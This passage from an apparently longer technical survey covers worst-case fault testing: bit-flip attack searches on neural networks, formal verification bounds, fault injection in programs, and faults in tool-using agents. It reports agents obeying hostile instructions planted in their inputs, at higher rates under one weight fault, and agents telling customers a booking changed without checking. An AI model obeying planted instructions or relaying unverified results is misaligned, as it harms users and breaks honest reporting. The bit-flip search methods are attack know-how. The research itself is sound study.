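Two general-purpose optimisers needed between 2 and 85 times as many trials on the first two programs, and found nothing on the password check within the limit. But they searched the full range of fault times, whereas RL-Q and SOBAS searched a range that the researchers had already narrowed to about a tenth of the full range for encryption, 1/37 for the password check and 1/125 for the loop. If the target errors occur only in the narrow range, even random trials there would succeed about 10, 37 and 125 times as often as random trials across the full range. The narrowing could therefore explain much of the advantage, and the trial counts don't include the work it took. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that only the comparison between RL-Q and SOBAS isolates the effect of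 the search method.

Whether RL-Q or SOBAS is better depends on what the tester wants to measure. RL-Q had lower medians for finding the first target error, though their results overlapped. After the first error, SOBAS reproduced it 7 to 21 times as often as RL-Q. On the encryption program, RL-Q found 30 percent more distinct settings that caused the error, for the same number of successes. In these tests a fault either produces the target error or doesn't, so neither method looks for the greatest damage. A worst-case search would need to use the size of the damage as feedback.

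### Five models, five searches each

A tester who runs an approximate search once can't tell how much the result depends on luck. Rakin and colleagues repeated their search five times on each of several smaller image classifiers, changing only the random sample of images. For ResNet-32 with 8-bit weights, the runs took 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips to bring accuracy below 11 percent. Eight flips were enough, so the 31-flip run used almost four times as many as necessary.

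In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) studied this variation more systematically. They trained two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-20 and VGG-11, five times each from different random starting weights. They then ran progressive bit search five times on each of the ten trained models, with a new sample of 256 images each time. The table shows the average number of flips needed to bring accuracy below each of four targets, with the standard deviation over the five searches in brackets. There are ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

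| Trained model | Below 75% | Below 50% | Below 25% | Below 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 1 | 3.4 (0.8) | 6.2 (1.7) | 8.8 (1.8) | 20.6 (5.1) |
| ResNet-20, 2 | 2.2 (0.4) | 4.4 (0.5) | 8.0 (0.6) | 18.8 (8.3) |
| ResNet-20, 3 | 3.0 (0.6) | 5.4 (0.8) | 9.6 (1.0) | 21.4 (4.5) |
| ResNet-20, 4 | 3.6 (0.5) | 6.6 (0.8) | 12.4 (1.0) | 27.4 (11.2) |
| ResNet-20, 5 | 1.6 (0.5) | 2.4 (0.5) | 3.6 (0.5) | 7.0 (2.1) |
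| VGG-11, 1 | 3.0 (0) | 6.8 (0.8) | 14.2 (4.2) | 72.0 (36.0) |
| VGG-11, 2 | 3.2 (0.4) | 7.0 (1.1) | 13.8 (2.7) | 55.4 (20.9) |
| VGG-11, 3 | 3.4 (0.5) | 8.4 (1.4) | 16.0 (2.2) | 81.6 (25.5) |
| VGG-11, 4 | 3.2 (0.4) | 6.6 (0.8) | 13.2 (1.5) | 42.6 (9.0) |
| VGG-11, 5 | 4.0 (0) | 9.0 (1.1) | 19.6 (3.8) | 113.2 (51.9) |

The searches need similar numbers of flips to halve a model's accuracy, but widely varying numbers to bring it close to guessing. For VGG-11, an average of 15 flips brings accuracy below 25 percent, and another 58 bring it below 11 percent. Most of the flips, and most of the variation in their number, therefore come after the model is already useless. Hector and colleagues recommend either fixing the number of flips or reporting results for several accuracy targets. Fixing the number also fits the definition of W(k).

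For a worst-case measurement, the run with the fewest flips would be more useful than the average. The fifth VGG-11 model needed a mean of 113.2 flips over five runs, with a standard deviation of 51.9, so at least one run needed 87 or fewer. That run gives a tighter upper limit on the smallest number of flips needed, but the published table doesn't show it.

The number of flips needed also varies between trained models. The fifth ResNet-20 needed about a third as many as the others to reach near-guessing accuracy, although it has the same design. An earlier study had released a VGG-11 model that needed only 10 flips. Hector and colleagues found that nearly all of that model's weights were close to zero, but one weight in each layer had a size of about 3. The largest weight in a layer sets the step size of its 8-bit integers, so a single outlier makes every flip in that layer change a weight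 by more. If a defence appears to double the number of flips needed, the difference may therefore come only from which trained model the researchers tested.

Hector and colleagues also found a network on which progressive bit search, the standard method, did badly. They built a digit classifier with four fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. A second version added a convolutional layer in front, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. In both networks the largest gradients were near the output, so the search made almost all its flips in the last layer.

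A search that could flip bits only in the first layer needed over 50 fewer flips than the standard search to bring accuracy down to 20 percent on the network with the convolutional layer. On the purely fully connected network, it needed nearly 40 more to bring accuracy down to 50 percent.

The result for the convolutional version proves that the standard search fell well short. A search of the whole network can choose any set of flips in the first layer, so a perfect one would never need more flips than a search limited to that layer. The standard search needed 50 more, so a tester who relied on it would have thought the network much sturdier than it is.

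Hector and colleagues attribute the failure to the search picking one flip at a time. Several flips in the first layer can reinforce each other as their effects pass through the network, but at each step a single flip in the last layer looks better. Each flip in a later layer also changes the gradients of the layers before it. After ten flips in the last layer, the gradients in the convolutional layer had grown considerably.

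### How can a tester tell whether a search came close?

Some checks can reveal a poor search, but only an exhaustive search or a proof can show that a search is good enough.

Restarts are the simplest check, but their value depends on what changes between runs. Greedy search on the six sensors ends at 4 points however it breaks ties, so a thousand repeats would all give the same wrong figure. Starting each run from a random sensor works much better. One run in three starts with A or B, and the next step then adds the other, so five runs have an 87 percent chance of finding the 60-point pair.

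Random starts are less effective in larger systems. With 200 sensors and one dangerous pair, only one run in 100 starts with a sensor from that pair, and each run measures 199 possible second faults. Finding the pair takes 19,900 trials on average, the same as the number of pairs.

A tester with a fixed amount of computing time must also choose between many short runs and a few long ones. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) studied this choice for a different kind of search, in which language models repeatedly improve computer programs. The best split depended on the method, the task and the budget. On one task, the method that ranked last with a single run ranked first with forty runs. Comparing fault searches after one run each could also produce a misleading ranking.

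Using several search methods helps because they tend to miss different faults. The restricted search by Hector and colleagues took almost no extra programming and exposed an error of more than 50 flips. Limiting the search to each layer in turn is easy to add to any search of a layered network. Ranking faults by a different score is also useful.

Another check is to search a small part of the fault space exhaustively and see whether the approximate method finds the same maximum there. For example, 200 chosen bits form 19,900 pairs, which would take about 23 minutes to measure at the speed of the ResNet8 tests in *TreeFI*. The test should include pairs because a method can rank single faults almost perfectly, as the gradient did for Levy and colleagues, and still choose poor combinations. It should also include components that are likely to interact, such as a component and its known backup,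 because 200 bits chosen at random from 58 million would probably contain no dangerous pair.

A tester can also plant a known failure and check whether the search finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed such a test for small changes to input images. They kept most of a classifier but replaced its last layer with one that sorts images into two groups. They trained this layer to put an original image in one group and some slightly altered versions, all within the permitted amount of change, in the other. A permitted change that switches the image's group therefore exists, and an adequate search should find one. They also tried random changes, because if those succeed easily, the test is too easy to show whether the search is adequate.

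Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, using the search from each defence's original evaluation. Eleven of the searches failed the test. Later work had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and stronger searches broke the other two. This is good evidence that the test identifies weak searches, though passing it doesn't show that a search would find other kinds of failure.

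For component faults, a tester could add two parameters to a model that have no effect when only one changes but ruin the output when both do. A greedy search would probably fail this test for the same reason that it misses sensors A and B. The tester would then know not to trust it on a system with backups.

Testers can also check for signs that a search is failing while it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes six ways gradient-based searches for harmful inputs fail and proposes tests to detect them automatically. One sign that applies directly to fault searches is a gradient of exactly zero for many weights, because the search then has no basis for ranking those weights.

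A plot of the maximum found so far against the number of trials shows whether the search was still making progress when it stopped. If the curve is still rising, more trials would probably find more damage. A flat curve is weaker evidence that they wouldn't. In random tests of sensor pairs, for example, the maximum usually reaches 4 points within a few draws and stays there until a draw happens to pick A and B. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, suggests suitably cautious wording for a short search that finds no failure in an economic simulation: "not falsified by the implemented search budget".

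The horizontal axis should count every evaluation, including failed restarts, gradient calculations and any runs used to train a surrogate. Plotting several methods on the same axes shows whether their ranking changes with the number of trials. If one method is ahead after 100 trials and another after 10,000, comparing them at only one of those points would be misleading.

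## Can the worst case be proved and not merely searched for?

A search tests one fault configuration at a time, so the effects of the configurations it skips remain unknown. A proof covers all allowed configurations at once by bounding how much any of them could change the result.

A proof method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can settle every case. A method that is sound but incomplete will sometimes fail to prove that a safe system is safe. A proved bound can also be loose, meaning far above the worst-case damage.

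### A formula for failed neurons

The simplest kind of proof is a formula. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, consider a chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them during ten years in a satellite. There are about 2 × 10^40 sets of 50 failed neurons, and an exhaustive test would have to try each set on every input. Their formula uses only the network's weights and a limit on the number of failures in each layer.

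A failed neuron here outputs zero. For a network with L hidden layers and one output, the output changes by at most

Σ (l = 1 to L) C_l × f_l × K^(L−l) × w_(L+1) × Π (m = l+1 to L) (N_m − f_m) × w_m.

In layer l, N_l is the number of neurons, f_l is the number that fail, C_l is the largest value a neuron can output, and w_l is the largest weight entering the layer, ignoring signs. w_(L+1) is the largest weight entering the output, and K is the steepest slope of the activation function.

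Each part of the formula matches a step in the error's path through the network:

1. The failed neurons in layer l each remove a signal of at most C_l.
2. Every neuron in the next layer receives the missing signals through weights of at most w_(l+1), so its input changes by at most f_l × C_l × w_(l+1).
3. The activation function multiplies that change by at most K.
4. All the working neurons in that layer pass their changes on, which multiplies the possible error by their number.
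5. The output adds up the errors that began in each layer.

Suppose a network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and every neuron's output is between 0 and 1. K is 0.25, the weights into the second layer are at most 0.5, and those into the output are at most 0.1. If one neuron fails in each layer, the second-layer failure changes the network's output by at most 0.1. The first-layer failure acts through the nine working neurons in the second layer and changes the output by at most 1 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 9 × 0.1 = 0.1125. Together, the two failures change the output by at most 0.2125, whichever neuron fails in each layer and whatever the input.

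A proof saves a great deal of time over testing every case. El Mhamdi and colleagues also measured the error directly in a digit classifier with 48 hidden neurons, and trying every set of up to five failures on 60,000 images took about two months.

### Why the formula can be too harsh

The formula assumes that every connection has the largest weight in its layer, every neuron is at its steepest slope and all the errors push the output in the same direction. Real networks rarely meet all three conditions at once, so the formula usually overestimates the error, and the overestimate compounds with each layer. With 1,000 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 0.1 and K equal to 1, each extra layer multiplies the bound by about 100. Ten such layers multiply it by about 10^20, which makes the bound useless if the output can only range from 0 to 1.

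El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the worst-case criterion is "too harsh" for a network that only has to work in reasonable average conditions. Part of this harshness comes from the worst case itself rather than the formula. In small random networks with ReLU activations, they measured the error that the most harmful set of failures caused on each input, and the largest of these errors was about 100 times their average.

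For average conditions, they replace the largest weight in each layer with the average weight and offer a proof that the result bounds the expected error. The proof multiplies the layers' average weights together, which isn't valid when the neurons with large incoming weights also have large outgoing weights. Suppose two first-layer neurons each output 1 and feed two second-layer neurons with K equal to 1. One second-layer neuron has incoming weights of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the other has only zero weights. The average weight is 1 in both places, so the formula predicts an error of at most 2 when a first-layer neuron fails, but the true error is 4. The bound that uses the largest weights is 8, which is loose but correct.

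The average version did work as an estimate in the digit classifiers tested. It also correctly identified which of four networks could lose three neurons and keep the average error below 0.15. The three that passed had been trained with some neurons randomly switched off.

A bound on the output can also be used to bound the loss in accuracy. If no score can change by more than 0.2, an image keeps its label whenever the highest score leads the next by more than 0.4. The loss in accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of images with a lead of 0.4 or less.

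### Turning a bit flip into an interval

A tighter proof has to use the network's actual weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a program that does this for networks with integer weights. It takes one input, or a small region of similar inputs, and checks whether flipping up to a set number of bits in any one parameter could change the network's label.

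They illustrate the problem with a four-bit weight of −1. Memory holds it as 1111, where the first bit counts as −8 and the others as 4, 2 and 1. Flipping one bit can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The network multiplies these integers by 1/7, so the weight is normally about −0.14. On one input, the second class's score equals this weight and the first class scores 0. Flipping the sign bit turns the −1 into 7, which raises the second class's score to 1 and changes the label.

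BFAVerifier works in two stages. The first stage goes through the parameters one at a time:

1. Find the range of values that the allowed flips can give the parameter, and split it into a negative and a non-negative part. In the example, these are −5 to −1 and the single value 7.
2. Pass each range through the network to get a range for every output score.
3. If the correct class has the highest score throughout, mark the parameter as safe.
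4. If not, cut the range in half and try again, down to single values if necessary.

In the example, values from −5 to −1 put the second score between −0.71 and −0.14. These scores are all below 0, so the values are safe. The value 7 is not safe, so the parameter goes on to the second stage.

The method for passing ranges through the network, SymPoly, keeps an upper and a lower limit for each neuron, written as weighted sums of earlier neurons. It extends DeepPoly, an older method that does the same for networks with fixed weights, to handle a weight that can vary.

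The limits are deliberately too wide in two ways. The range from −5 to −1 includes −4, which no single flip can produce. SymPoly also replaces the bend in a ReLU with straight lines. If a neuron's input lies between −1 and 3, the upper limit is a line rising from 0 to 3 over that range. At an input of 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the line allows values up to 0.75. The proof is still sound, but a check may fail because of a value that could never occur.

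The second stage checks the remaining parameters with a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each possible faulty value gets a 0-or-1 variable, and these variables must add up to 1, so exactly one fault is present. Other constraints describe the network and the allowed inputs, and a final one requires the network to output a wrong label. Any solution is a real harmful flip, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is safe for that case.

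For ReLU networks, the two stages together are sound and, if the solver has enough time, complete. The second stage would have to approximate smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, so Zhang and colleagues use only the first stage for them.

Working with ranges saves the most time when a parameter has many possible faulty values. Up to four bit flips can produce 162 faulty values in an 8-bit parameter, but only 15 in a 4-bit parameter. Zhang and colleagues compared their first stage with checking each value separately, in networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons. On a graphics processor, the time fell from about 488 to 15 hours for 8-bit networks and from 73 to 14 hours for 4-bit networks. The first stage proved between 95 and 99 percent of the parameters safe, depending on the number of flips and the size of the input region. The tests sampled at most 100 weights and 100 biases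 per layer, so the largest networks were never fully checked.

### Almost every parameter safe, but a harmful flip in most cases

The full checks covered smaller networks. Each case in the table combines one network, one input region or safety rule, and one limit on the number of flipped bits. Each case had a time limit of one hour.

| Networks | Cases | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Undecided |
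|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six digit classifiers with 10 to 50 neurons per layer (8-bit, one flip, unaltered images) | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, six layers of 50 neurons (8-bit, up to four flips) | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digit classifiers with three or five layers of 100 neurons (4-bit and 8-bit, up to four flips, some altered images) | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |

The share of parameters proved safe is a poor guide to whether a harmful flip exists, because it can hide the worst fault just as an average over random faults can. In the collision-avoidance networks, the first stage proved an average of 98.0 to 99.9 percent of the parameters safe, depending on the rule, yet four fifths of the cases had at least one harmful flip. One digit classifier with five layers of 50 neurons had 99.9 percent of its parameters proved safe, but had a harmful flip for each of its 20 images.

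Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger networks resist bit flips better. The two networks with 100 neurons per layer did pass all 40 cases under the conditions in the first row. But the classifier with five layers of 30 neurons passed all 20 of its cases, while the one with five layers of 50 failed all 20, so size alone doesn't explain which networks pass.

Most of the undecided cases come from trying to prove safety for a whole region of inputs. In the 4-bit networks with 100 neurons per layer, all 39 undecided cases involved the largest of the three regions, and they made up almost a third of the cases for that region. Raising the time limit to four hours settled some of the 39.

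Each answer covers one image, but together they bound the worst-case drop in accuracy over a set of images. The classifier with three layers of 30 neurons was safe on 11 of its 20 images and had a harmful flip for each of the other nine. If it labels all 20 correctly before any flip, the worst single flip lowers its accuracy on them by between 5 and 45 percentage points. The exact drop depends on how many of the nine images the same flip can make it mislabel, and checking each image separately doesn't establish this.

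### What happens with two faulty parameters?

By default, BFAVerifier allows flips in only one parameter, in any number up to the limit. The larger network with 100 neurons per layer has about 130,000 parameters, which form 8.4 billion pairs. The first stage checked roughly 60 parameters a second on networks of this size when the images could vary. At that speed, checking every pair would take more than four years for a single case. Zhang and colleagues say that SymPoly can handle several uncertain parameters at once, but they leave grouping the pairs efficiently to future work.

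Backup components make pairs of faults important here, as in a greedy search, and a proof about single faults does not cover pairs.

Faults that vary continuously, such as drifting weights on an analog chip, raise a different difficulty because the weights become unknowns. Solvers handle a fixed weight times an unknown signal well because the expression is linear, but if the weight is also unknown, the expression is a product of two unknowns and no longer linear.

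Wurm proves that this makes exact checking as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even if each weight can vary only slightly and the network has no nonlinear activation functions. With fixed weights, the standard checks on such a network take polynomial time. The result concerns the hardest networks, so some real ones may still be easy to check. It also does not rule out quick but loose bounds, such as the formula for failed neurons.

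Floating-point weights are a problem even when only one parameter is faulty, because flipping a high exponent bit can make the parameter's range of possible values so wide that the limits on the network's outputs become enormous. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested their method on networks with floating-point weights. They think searching directly for harmful flips is more practical, because one almost always exists.

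### Proofs for language models with billions of parameters

The largest networks with a worst-case guarantee over weight changes appear to be the language models OLMoE-1B-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM2-1.7B. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) proves that certain weights can change sign or become zero, in any combination, without changing the model's predictions on a stated set of texts.

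The weights are in the output head, the last layer, which gives each possible next word a score. An error there doesn't pass through any more layers, which makes the proof much easier. If a weight w multiplies a signal x, changing the weight's sign moves the score by 2 × |w × x|, and setting it to zero moves the score by half as much. A proof can add up the largest changes that the selected weights could make. If the total is too small for any other word to outscore the top one, no combination of these faults can change the prediction. The proof doesn't have to list the combinations, of which there are at least 2^1000 for 1,000 weights.

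However, the method selects weights that it can prove safe, so its results reveal little about a model's worst-case damage when any weight may fail. Guo and colleagues found single flips that reduced other language models of similar size to zero accuracy, and a certificate for a chosen group of weights in the last layer wouldn't rule out such flips elsewhere. The method is more useful for deciding which weights need no protection.

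The guarantee is also weaker for texts outside the stated set. Eamaz and Soltanalian test the certificate on fresh texts to bound the probability that at least one allowed combination of faults changes a prediction. If none of n independent texts shows a possible change, the 3/n rule from random testing bounds that probability. Only the texts are random, and the guarantee for each tested text still covers the worst combination of faults.

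### Faults in the surrounding program

A model runs inside ordinary software that prepares its inputs and acts on its outputs. A fault in that software can skip a safety check even if the model's weights are intact, so a proof about the weights alone doesn't establish the worst case.

Symbolic execution can examine many runs of a program together. It replaces each input with a symbol, follows the program's possible paths and records the conditions that lead down each one. A solver then checks whether any input meets the conditions on a path that ends in failure. Zhou and Wang add faults by giving every jump instruction a switch that, when on, makes the program ignore the jump and continue to the next instruction. A counter adds up the faults on each path, and the search abandons a path once its faults exceed the number allowed.

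The first example is a short program with an if-else statement. The program has two possible paths without faults and five with up to two faults. On one of the new paths, a single skipped jump makes the program run both branches, which violates a condition that holds on every fault-free run.

The number of paths grows quickly with program length, so Zhou and Wang also reuse results from paths already explored. When two paths reach the same point, the method checks whether its earlier exploration from that point covers every state the new path could be in. If it does, the search can skip the rest of the new path without missing a new kind of failure. On some programs, this made the analysis orders of magnitude faster.

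They tested 112 C programs, none of them AI models, and found violations in 90. Among eight versions of a PIN-checking program, five failed with one fault. The other three showed no violation with one fault but failed with two.

Lacombe, Feliot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Static Analysis and Dynamic Symbolic Execution in a Toolchain*, found a similar result for the program that starts up a secure USB storage device. After their repairs, the program withstood any single fault in their fault model but not two. A program proved to withstand a given number of faults may therefore still fail with one more.

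Not all of the 22 programs in which the search found no violation are proved safe. Zhou and Wang limited the number of steps the search could take, and for programs with unbounded loops they usually stopped each path at a depth of 50. The search would miss a failure that needs a longer run. They describe their tool as a way to find violations and point to other methods for proving that none exist. Their fault model also covers only skipped jumps, so corrupted data could still cause a failure.

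Lacombe and colleagues reduce the work by combining two methods, much as BFAVerifier does. A fast, approximate analysis first removes the fault locations that provably can't affect the safety property, and symbolic execution then examines the rest. Lacombe and colleagues warn that some symbolic tools replace difficult symbols with specific values to keep the calculation manageable. These tools can then miss real paths or report impossible ones, so they may lose both soundness and completeness.

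### Working backwards from a successful run

Systems made of many communicating programs have too many possible failures to test one by one. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) presents a method that starts from a successful run. The method records the outcome's lineage, meaning the steps and messages that led to it. It then looks for a combination of faults that would have blocked every recorded route to that outcome, and injects it. If the system still succeeds by another route, the method adds that route to the record and searches again. The process ends when the system fails or when no combination of faults within the set limits could block every known route.

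This approach suits systems with backups. In the six-sensor example, suppose success means losing less than 50 points. A normal run might use only sensor A, so the method would first disable A. The system would switch to B, and the method would infer from the new record that it must disable A and B together to block both routes. It would do that in the next test and find the 60-point loss. The method would work just as quickly with 200 sensors.

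The program Molly found seven critical bugs in 14 systems designed to tolerate faults. For the other seven systems, it guaranteed that no violation existed in runs up to a stated length. The guarantee holds only for the given input and fault model, and only if the record of routes to success is complete.

"Sound" means different things for fault injectors and network verifiers. *Improving automated fault injection*, an article about the method, calls a fault injector sound if every failure it reports is real, and complete if finishing without a failure proves that none exists for the given input and limits. A sound injector may therefore miss failures. A network verifier such as BFAVerifier is sound if every network it proves safe really is safe, though it may still raise false alarms.

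The guarantee is harder to achieve in a commercial system. In *monkeys in lab coats*, Alvaro and Andrus describe applying the method at Netflix to a task involving about 100 services. Each service can either work or fail, so there are about 2^100 possible combinations. They found six critical bugs in 200 experiments, but they leave collecting richer lineage and exploring different orders of events to future work. A missing route or an untested order of events could hide another failure, so the six bugs show that the search was effective but don't prove that no others remain.

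## How are tool-using agents tested for faults, and what changes when their behaviour varies?

Researchers who test language-model agents for faults have mostly chosen the faults at random. Of three studies from 2026, one makes a new random draw at every tool call, another usually makes a single draw that applies to the whole task, and the third changes a random weight in the model itself.

### A new draw at every tool call

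*ReliabilityBench* has 20 tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight, and judges success by the final state of a simulated calendar, booking system, help desk or shop. In the runs with faults, each tool call has a 17.5 percent chance of going wrong. The tool may time out, reject the call because it has had too many requests, or return a partial reply, outdated data or data in a changed format. The study has 1,280 episodes, with two runs for each combination of task, agent and settings. Faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 percent for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and by 10 percent for one that also reflects on its failures.

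Random draws rarely produce any particular combination of faults. In a task with four tool calls, two or more calls go wrong in about 14 percent of runs. The chance of a rate limit on the second call, out-of-date data on the third and no other fault is about 1 in 1,300. If that pair of faults caused one of the tasks to fail, the benchmark would almost certainly miss it.

An exhaustive search of such pairs would be cheap. With four calls and five types of fault, there are 171 configurations of at most two faults: one with no fault, 20 with one and 150 with two. Running each configuration ten times on all 20 tasks would take 34,200 episodes. At about $0.00025 per episode with the cheaper of the two models in the study, the search would cost about $9. The actual cost would differ somewhat because tasks vary in length and agents make extra calls after a fault.

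### One fault that usually lasts for the whole task

Iannillo and colleagues based their faults on real incidents. They classified 57,240 discussion threads about open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. They used these threads to list 18 kinds of fault, each combining an effect, such as an error message or wrong words, with a duration. The probability of each kind matches its share of the reported incidents.

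The experiment combined 25 tasks with two models, three agent frameworks, three random seeds and three test conditions, for 1,350 runs in total. Faults were switched on in 450 of these. In those runs, the average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, and the model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as the one with 20 billion. No fault was triggered in 55 of the 450 runs, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those 55 runs increases the drop from 60 to 67 percent.

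The design barely tests the timing of faults. The program draws a fault at the first tool call and applies it to every tool, and 91 percent of the faults drawn are permanent. Most runs therefore show how an agent copes when all its tools are faulty from start to finish. They provide little evidence of how it copes with a tool that works for three calls and then fails. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were temporary, which Iannillo and colleagues consider too few to describe the effect of such faults.

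Combinations of fault types are also rare, because a second type can appear only after the first has ended. Even some single faults get little testing. For example, a permanent delay has a probability of 1.1 percent, so about five of the 450 runs across 25 tasks would include one.

The score fell by 97 percent on a task that needed live data about games and by 19 percent on a unit-conversion task. Each figure averages over whatever faults came up in that task's 18 runs, so the figures show which task was most vulnerable but not which fault did the most damage.

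### Two flipped bits in one weight

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, put faults in the model rather than in its tools. In each faulted run, they picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits, since error-correcting memory can repair a single flip. The weight stayed corrupted for the whole task. Of their 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, more than 4,300 had faults.

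An agent can sometimes recover from an error that would be final in a single answer. On AgentDojo, a set of multi-step, office-style tasks, agents completed the task in 3 to 26 percent of the runs with a malformed tool call, depending on the model. Some tried again after the call changed nothing. They never recovered when the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit.

On a test of smart-home commands, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent, while the average output length rose by 51 percent. Across all three benchmarks, 96 percent of the extra output came from a few runs that repeated themselves endlessly, so the average increase mostly reflects those runs.

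Rubey and colleagues also measured how often an agent obeyed hostile instructions planted in the material it was reading. Averaged over random faults, the rate for their main model hardly changed, from 32.7 to 32.5 percent. They then took one fault that had led to such a failure and replayed it on all the AgentDojo samples. The rate rose from 31 to 43 percent overall, and from 57 to 92 percent on tasks involving a workplace chat program. The agent completed 58 percent of its ordinary tasks, up from 56 percent, so a test of normal performance would not have revealed the problem.

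The worst case could be far higher than 43 percent. The model has 27 billion weights. If each takes 16 bits, there are 120 ways to flip two bits in a single weight, and about 3 trillion such faults across the model. The replayed fault came from a few thousand random draws, and Rubey and colleagues did not search for a worse one. Their fault model also excludes flips in two different weights and faults that appear partway through a task.

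### Choosing which agents fail, and when

When several agents work together, a tester can choose which ones to make faulty. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, tested groups of seven agents that answered questions and revised their answers after seeing their neighbours' replies. The faulty agents ran a weaker model, which often answered wrongly.

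In a star arrangement, six outer agents communicate only with a central agent. Zheng and colleagues made six of the seven agents faulty and used ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. When the only fault-free agent was at the centre, 94.3 percent of the final answers were correct, compared with 34.3 percent when it was on the outside. The fault-free agent's position mattered less on school mathematics problems, where the figures were 87.1 and 74.3 percent.

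Zheng and colleagues list random placement as a baseline, and the star's symmetry makes it possible to estimate that result. A randomly placed sound agent lands at the centre one time in seven, so average accuracy on the harmless questions would be about

(94.3 + 6 × 34.3) / 7 = 42.9 percent.

Random placement comes close to the worst case here because six faulty agents nearly always include the centre. With only one faulty agent, random placement would miss the centre six times in seven. Symmetry also makes an exhaustive search easy, because cases differ only in whether the centre is faulty and how many outer agents are faulty, which gives 14 cases.

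Timing is harder to search, because the most damaging moment for a fault depends on what the agents are doing. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, trained an adversary called the Switcher to choose when to cause a fault. Their agents are players in simulated team games, not language models with tools. At each step, the Switcher receives the state of the game and either does nothing or makes one agent malfunction. The other agents learn to cope with the malfunctions while the Switcher is being trained.

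One version, MARTA-B, gives the Switcher a budget of n malfunctions. It adds the number remaining, y, to the state of the game, so that the Switcher can learn whether to use a malfunction now or save it. If the agents' behaviour is fixed, the lowest total reward V that the Switcher can force from state s is the smaller of

- no malfunction now: expected reward + γ × expected V(next state, y)
- the most harmful malfunction now: expected reward + γ × expected V(next state, y − 1),

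where γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. When y is zero, only the first option remains.

This method searches timing and combinations together, since the Switcher can make different agents malfunction at different moments. The main experiments use a version that penalises each malfunction instead of limiting the total number. In a game where agents cross road junctions without colliding, the Switcher in this version concentrated malfunctions at the junctions and the entry and exit points. In a pursuit game, agents trained against the Switcher did much better than agents trained with malfunctions at random times.

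These results are about training, and they don't show how close the Switcher comes to the worst case. MARTA-B's budget also covers all of training, whereas a fault budget for testing would apply to each run. A tester could adapt the method by freezing the agents and training only the Switcher, with a budget for each run. The result would still be the most damage the search found, which could be less than the worst case.

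### Spending more trials on tasks that fail

Agent runs are slow and expensive, so how testers divide them among tasks also matters. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of trials among 70 airline-booking tasks. They injected no faults, so the failures were the agent's own mistakes. Each task had an impact score from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an action that can't be reversed.

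Their method keeps a probability distribution for each task's failure rate. After f failures and s successes, this is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + f and 1 + s, which starts flat and narrows as results come in. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a possible failure rate for each task from its distribution.
2. Multiply it by the task's impact score.
3. Run the task with the highest product and update its distribution.

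The random draw can select little-tested tasks because their distributions are wide. The full version also predicts failure rates from features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment, which helps when few results are available.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested the method on 824 recorded runs. With 50 trials, it found failures with a total impact of 215.4, which was 86 percent of the maximum possible (250). When they spread the trials evenly, the total was 62.2, or 25 percent. A third of the evenly spread trials went to tasks that never failed in any recorded run. With 700 trials, the shares were closer, at 99.7 and 81.2 percent.

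The 86 percent figure counts a task again each time it fails. Each task had 6 to 17 recorded runs, so a few high-impact tasks that nearly always fail could account for most of the total. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

The same approach could divide trials among fault configurations instead of tasks, but its goal would have to change. A worst-case search needs to identify the configuration with the highest expected damage, and collecting many failures from the third-worst one doesn't help with that.

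### The same fault can have different effects

An agent may behave differently each time it attempts a task, even with the same fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,191 runs with faults. In one type of fault, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. The agent may look up the reservation and discover the problem before or after it tells the customer that the flight has changed, or it may never discover it.

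He and colleagues repeated many of their tests up to three times with the same fault and the same model. In 11 of 89 cases, the agent saw the contrary evidence at different points in different runs. Two of the three models in these cases ran at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's choices as predictable as possible, so a low temperature does not guarantee identical runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury cite a coding benchmark on which the score, also at temperature zero, varied by 2 to 6 points depending on which run the researchers counted.

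Small details of the tools can have a larger effect. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to check the reservation, the number that checked fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to 115. The damage from a fault therefore depends on the exact wording of the tools as well as on the agent.

### Why the highest of many noisy results is too high

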